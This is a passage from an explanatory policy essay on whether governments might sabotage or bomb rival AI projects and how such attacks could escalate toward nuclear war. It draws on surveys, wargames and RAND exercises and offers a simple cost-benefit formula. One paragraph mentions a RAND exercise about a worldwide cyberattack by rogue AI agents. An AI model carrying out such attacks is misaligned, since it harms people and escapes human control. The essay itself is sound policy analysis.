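Nobody has tested either prediction in peacetime. Ukraine's drones hit Yandex's data centers and Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the two countries had already been at war for more than four years. The other evidence comes from earlier cyberattacks, surveys and exercises, in which the stakes were mostly much lower than a state's survival.

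### How could an attack escalate?

The victim's most obvious response is to sabotage the attacker's AI project in return. The United States and China both have AI projects to sabotage, so they could trade cyberattacks for some time without killing anyone. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that in a simple game between the two countries, each sabotages the other even though both would grow faster if they cooperated. That version of the game has only one round, so it leaves out later retaliation, which might make sabotage less attractive.

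Bombing is harder to answer in kind. If American missiles destroyed a data center in China, China would have great difficulty doing the same in Virginia or Texas. It could more easily hit American bases in Japan and Guam, or the factories in Taiwan that make American chips. China might consider that a fair exchange, but the United States would have lost soldiers or seen a partner attacked, and would probably want to respond.

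An attack can also damage systems that the armed forces use. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also run data centers for AI. If malware aimed at a training run also shut down military computers, American commanders might think a war was starting. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict*, a chapter of *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, argues that cyber operations are most likely to escalate when they seem to weaken a state's ability to fight, especially once fighting has begun. The chapter's scenarios are plausible but hypothetical.

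Damage to the systems that control nuclear weapons would be worse still. The 2018 American policy on nuclear retaliation specifically mentioned attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, thinks conventional and nuclear forces will inevitably become more entangled. One of its examples is Ukraine's Spider Web operation of June 2025. Smuggled drones damaged Russian bombers, some of a type that can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response.

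*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems might affect the risk of nuclear war. Teams acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country in a crisis. Some learned that the enemy might be able to hack their nuclear command system, and some had a way to hack the enemy's. Teams that feared being hacked did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their own cyber weapon too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. A government that felt sure it could quietly disable a rival's AI project might be similarly reckless.

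The victim might also blame the wrong country. As the online magazine War on the Rocks points out, a cyberattacker is hard to identify quickly and confidently enough to justify retaliation. Russia, for example, could gain from sabotaging an American project if Washington blamed China. A nervous government might mistake an ordinary training failure for an attack.

The culprit could even be an AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants, playing the US president's senior security advisers, wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliating against China would not stop a rogue AI, and might deprive the United States of the help it needed to contain one.

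Uncertainty about who attacked may at least slow retaliation. Kreps and Das found in a survey experiment (*Warring from the virtual to the real*) that Americans supported retaliation more when both political parties agreed on who was responsible. Blaming the wrong country would therefore be most dangerous if both parties believed it.

Finally, a government may attack because it expects to lose the chance. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival could soon neutralize its nuclear weapons. A first act of sabotage would add to this pressure. The victim would start protecting its data centers, so the attacker would have to strike again soon or give up. The victim might expect that second attack and put its forces on alert, as China did when it feared a Soviet strike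 in 1969.

In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race would be safer, because governments would spend less time guessing how far their rivals had got. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes developers careless. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, gives a reason to worry less that a country will attack a rival for fear that it will soon be too late. Armies adapt to each other's new weapons, so the first country to build AGI would gain less in a war than one might expect, though this will restrain leaders only if they believe it.

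### Why have cyberattacks rarely brought armed retaliation?

Governments have responded to cyberattacks with hacking, sanctions and criminal charges, but hardly ever with bombs. In May 2019 Israel did bomb a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

One explanation is that people see a cyberattack as a different kind of act from a bombing. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that varied in means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and, separately, in damage. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. Kreps and Schneider call this barrier to escalation a firebreak, after the strips of land cleared to stop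 forest fires.

The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, reports similar results from another study. In the study's games, players making decisions for Beijing preferred gathering intelligence and lobbying other governments to hacking back. The researchers then surveyed 800 people online. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic measures, and 18 percent chose an escalatory attack.

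This restraint can break down when an attack kills people. Kreps and Das found that Americans were much more likely to support airstrikes in response to a cyberattack that had killed people than to one that had only done economic damage. This supports Hendrycks's advice about remote sites, since malware that burned out chips at one would probably kill nobody, while an attack on a city's power grid might kill people.

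This evidence may not fully apply to an attack on a project that a government considered vital. The surveys mostly asked ordinary Americans about hypothetical crises, and Chinese or American leaders might choose differently if they thought their country's survival was in danger. According to War on the Rocks, scholars explain past restraint after cyberattacks partly by the limited damage that cyber weapons have done. Stuxnet did not lead to war, but it probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. Sabotage that ended a bid for superintelligence would do far more harm, and there is no precedent for how a nuclear power would respond.

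The timing of an attack could matter as much as the damage. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can ease tensions in calm periods but make war more likely in a serious crisis, when each side is watching for signs of an imminent attack. The last months before someone builds a superintelligence might be such a crisis. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* warns that too much of the writing on this subject, both optimistic and pessimistic, consists of untested guesses about how leaders would behave.

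### Would bombing cross a new threshold?

Stokes expects very different reactions to sabotage and bombing. He writes that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation," as Wilkins reports, but he thinks bombing would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

In the firebreak experiments, people judged an attack partly by the weapon, which supports this distinction. However, the cyberattacks that governments have tolerated so far did little lasting damage. Stokes's prediction is therefore most likely to hold for minor sabotage, which is also the least likely to stop an AI project. It is also unclear which side of the threshold some sabotage would fall on. For example, malware that set fire to a building would be a cyberattack, but television footage of the fire would look like the result of a bombing.

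The closest precedent for bombing is the accidental American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo. It killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called it a mistake, apologized and paid compensation. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts but did not retaliate with force. So bombing Chinese property does not automatically lead to war. But a strike on a data center in China would be deliberate, and the United States could hardly apologize for it while threatening to do it again. The Chinese news site Guancha wrote that Stokes's proposal would push technological competition straight into a hot war.

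### What did players do in RAND's exercises?

RAND has also run a series of exercises, called *Infinite Potential*, to test how American officials might react to a Chinese project. Rich Girven, who works on the series, describes it as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy debate that is still mostly speculation.

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants played the president's advisers, and a simulated national security adviser led the discussion. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support and said it had already crossed a performance threshold for AGI.

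The participants often wanted to speed up American AI with investment and looser energy rules. Whether they would also disrupt China's project depended mainly on what they believed about AGI. Those who expected AGI to give the first country to build it a lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that could destabilize relations with China, and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures to act quickly. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity tended to favor countering China's progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

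These results suggest that American advisers would not automatically choose sabotage, but that belief in a decisive advantage could quickly push them toward it. They are much weaker evidence about whether sabotage would lead to war, because the participants advised only the American side.

### What if only missiles were left?

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better cyber defenses could make war more likely if sabotage is much safer than bombing. They expect governments to guard frontier projects more closely as the stakes rise. A developer could also use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair flaws in its own software, and use AI surveillance to catch spies. If these defenses worked, a rival that wanted to stop the project would have to use missiles.

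The defenses don't have to be perfect for this to happen. A rival might break in but fail to do enough damage, or one of several rivals might be too weak at hacking to rely on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that if a developer started hiding its work, a rival might fire missiles at a data center because it wrongly believed that the most advanced AI was training there.

They also recall that when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy used the saying that somebody always fails to get the word. An AI company that had not understood a rival's redline could also cross it by accident.

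Better defenses would also prevent many attacks, so their overall effect on the risk of war depends on how often a government that could no longer sabotage a project would bomb it instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival had a 60 percent chance of sabotaging a poorly defended project, and that sabotage had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war would be 0.6 percent. Now suppose that strong defenses ruled out sabotage, and that bombing had a 20 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. The defenses would raise the risk only if the rival was more than 3 percent likely to bomb the project. If the rival was 20 percent likely to bomb it, the risk would be 4 percent.

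The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend might keep that likelihood low if the AI sector were large and scattered, because bombing it would also look pointless. It would work less well if the decisive project were in one enormous data center, because defenses against hackers would not protect the building from bombs.

AI companies are not close to having such strong defenses, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which companies were generally at level two or three in 2025. Only the top level would stop the best-equipped governments. They say that a race without deterrence would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and that they cannot tell which risk is greater.

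### Weighing the danger against the risk of war

A government that is considering an attack has to compare the danger it would avert with the extra danger of war. The attack makes sense only if

p × s × D > q × W.

Here p is the chance that the project will cause a catastrophe if nobody attacks it, s is the chance that the attack would prevent that catastrophe, and D is how bad the catastrophe would be. On the other side, q is how much the attack would raise the chance of nuclear war, and W is how bad that war would be. The formula leaves out smaller losses, such as deaths in the attack itself.

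Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 10 percent, s is 20 percent, and the catastrophe would be twice as bad as a nuclear war. The attack would then be worth the risk if it raised the chance of war by less than 4 percentage points. Sabotage that raised it by half a point would meet that condition, but bombing that raised it by 10 points would not.

The table shows how the acceptable increase changes when one estimate changes and the others stay the same.

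| Estimate | Starting value | Acceptable increase in the chance of war with a lower value | Acceptable increase with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without an attack (p) | 10% | 0.4 points, if p is 1% | 36 points, if p is 90% |
| Chance that the attack prevents it (s) | 20% | 1 point, if s is 5% | 8 points, if s is 40% |
| How bad the catastrophe is compared with the war (D ÷ W) | 2 times | 2 points, if equally bad | 8 points, if 4 times as bad |

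Only the first estimate, the chance of catastrophe, changes the decision. At 1 percent, even sabotage fails the test, and at 90 percent, even bombing passes. The ranges are invented, but the first is the widest because informed people disagree that much about superintelligence. Yudkowsky would put the chance close to 100 percent, which explains why he would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

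The last estimate can decide the result for people who give great weight to future generations. They might consider human extinction thousands of times as bad as a nuclear war with survivors, which would make almost any risk of war acceptable. A government might instead fear foreign domination and consider it half as bad as nuclear war. Bombing would then fail the test even if domination was 90 percent likely, because the acceptable increase in the risk of war would be only 9 percentage points. The government might still choose sabotage.

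Evidence that raises p may also raise q, because a country would fight to protect a project that could decide its future. However, q counts only the risk that bombing adds. If an unchecked race had a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, and bombing raised that to 12 percent, q would be 7 percentage points.

### A weak holdout, a nuclear rival and a company on an ally's soil

A small country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be the least dangerous target. It could not start a nuclear war, and if it could not replace its chips, the attack would have a good chance of working. If s were 60 percent, the attack would be justified under the starting numbers even if it raised the chance of war by up to 12 points, and the real increase would probably be far smaller. But such a country is also unlikely to build a superintelligence while larger ones are racing ahead, so an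 attack would usually avert little danger. The danger would be greater if a treaty had stopped everyone else and this country kept working for years. The attacker should also expect non-nuclear retaliation, as when Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, blocked the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

North Korea, Yudkowsky's example, does not belong in this group because it has nuclear weapons. An attack might work because the country has few chips to lose, but its leaders might see the bombing of a data center as the start of an attempt to overthrow them. The coalition's advance warnings would help only if North Korea believed that the attack would stop at the data center.

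Almost every estimate except p is less favorable to an attack on the United States or China. Their projects are the most likely to reach superintelligence, but both countries could replace many of their losses and have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack on their data centers. Sabotage might still pass the test against either country, but bombing would pass only if the attacker thought a catastrophe was very likely and had good reason to expect more than a short delay.

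A government that fears an AI project run by a company in an allied country usually has better options than attacking it. The United States, for example, could ask the British or French government to close a laboratory, or could cut off the laboratory's supply of American chips. Sabotage would be unlikely to start a war between allies, but it could do serious political damage if discovered. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor, killing a photographer. New Zealand police caught two of the agents, and France had to admit responsibility, apologize and pay compensation.

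The risk is much greater if the host country is the rival's ally. China might see an American company's data center in Japan or Europe as a safer target than one in Texas. But the United States has promised to defend those countries, and NATO's leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger the alliance's mutual defense clause. Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington would risk a nuclear war over a foreign building, while American leaders might feel they had to respond to keep their other allies' trust.
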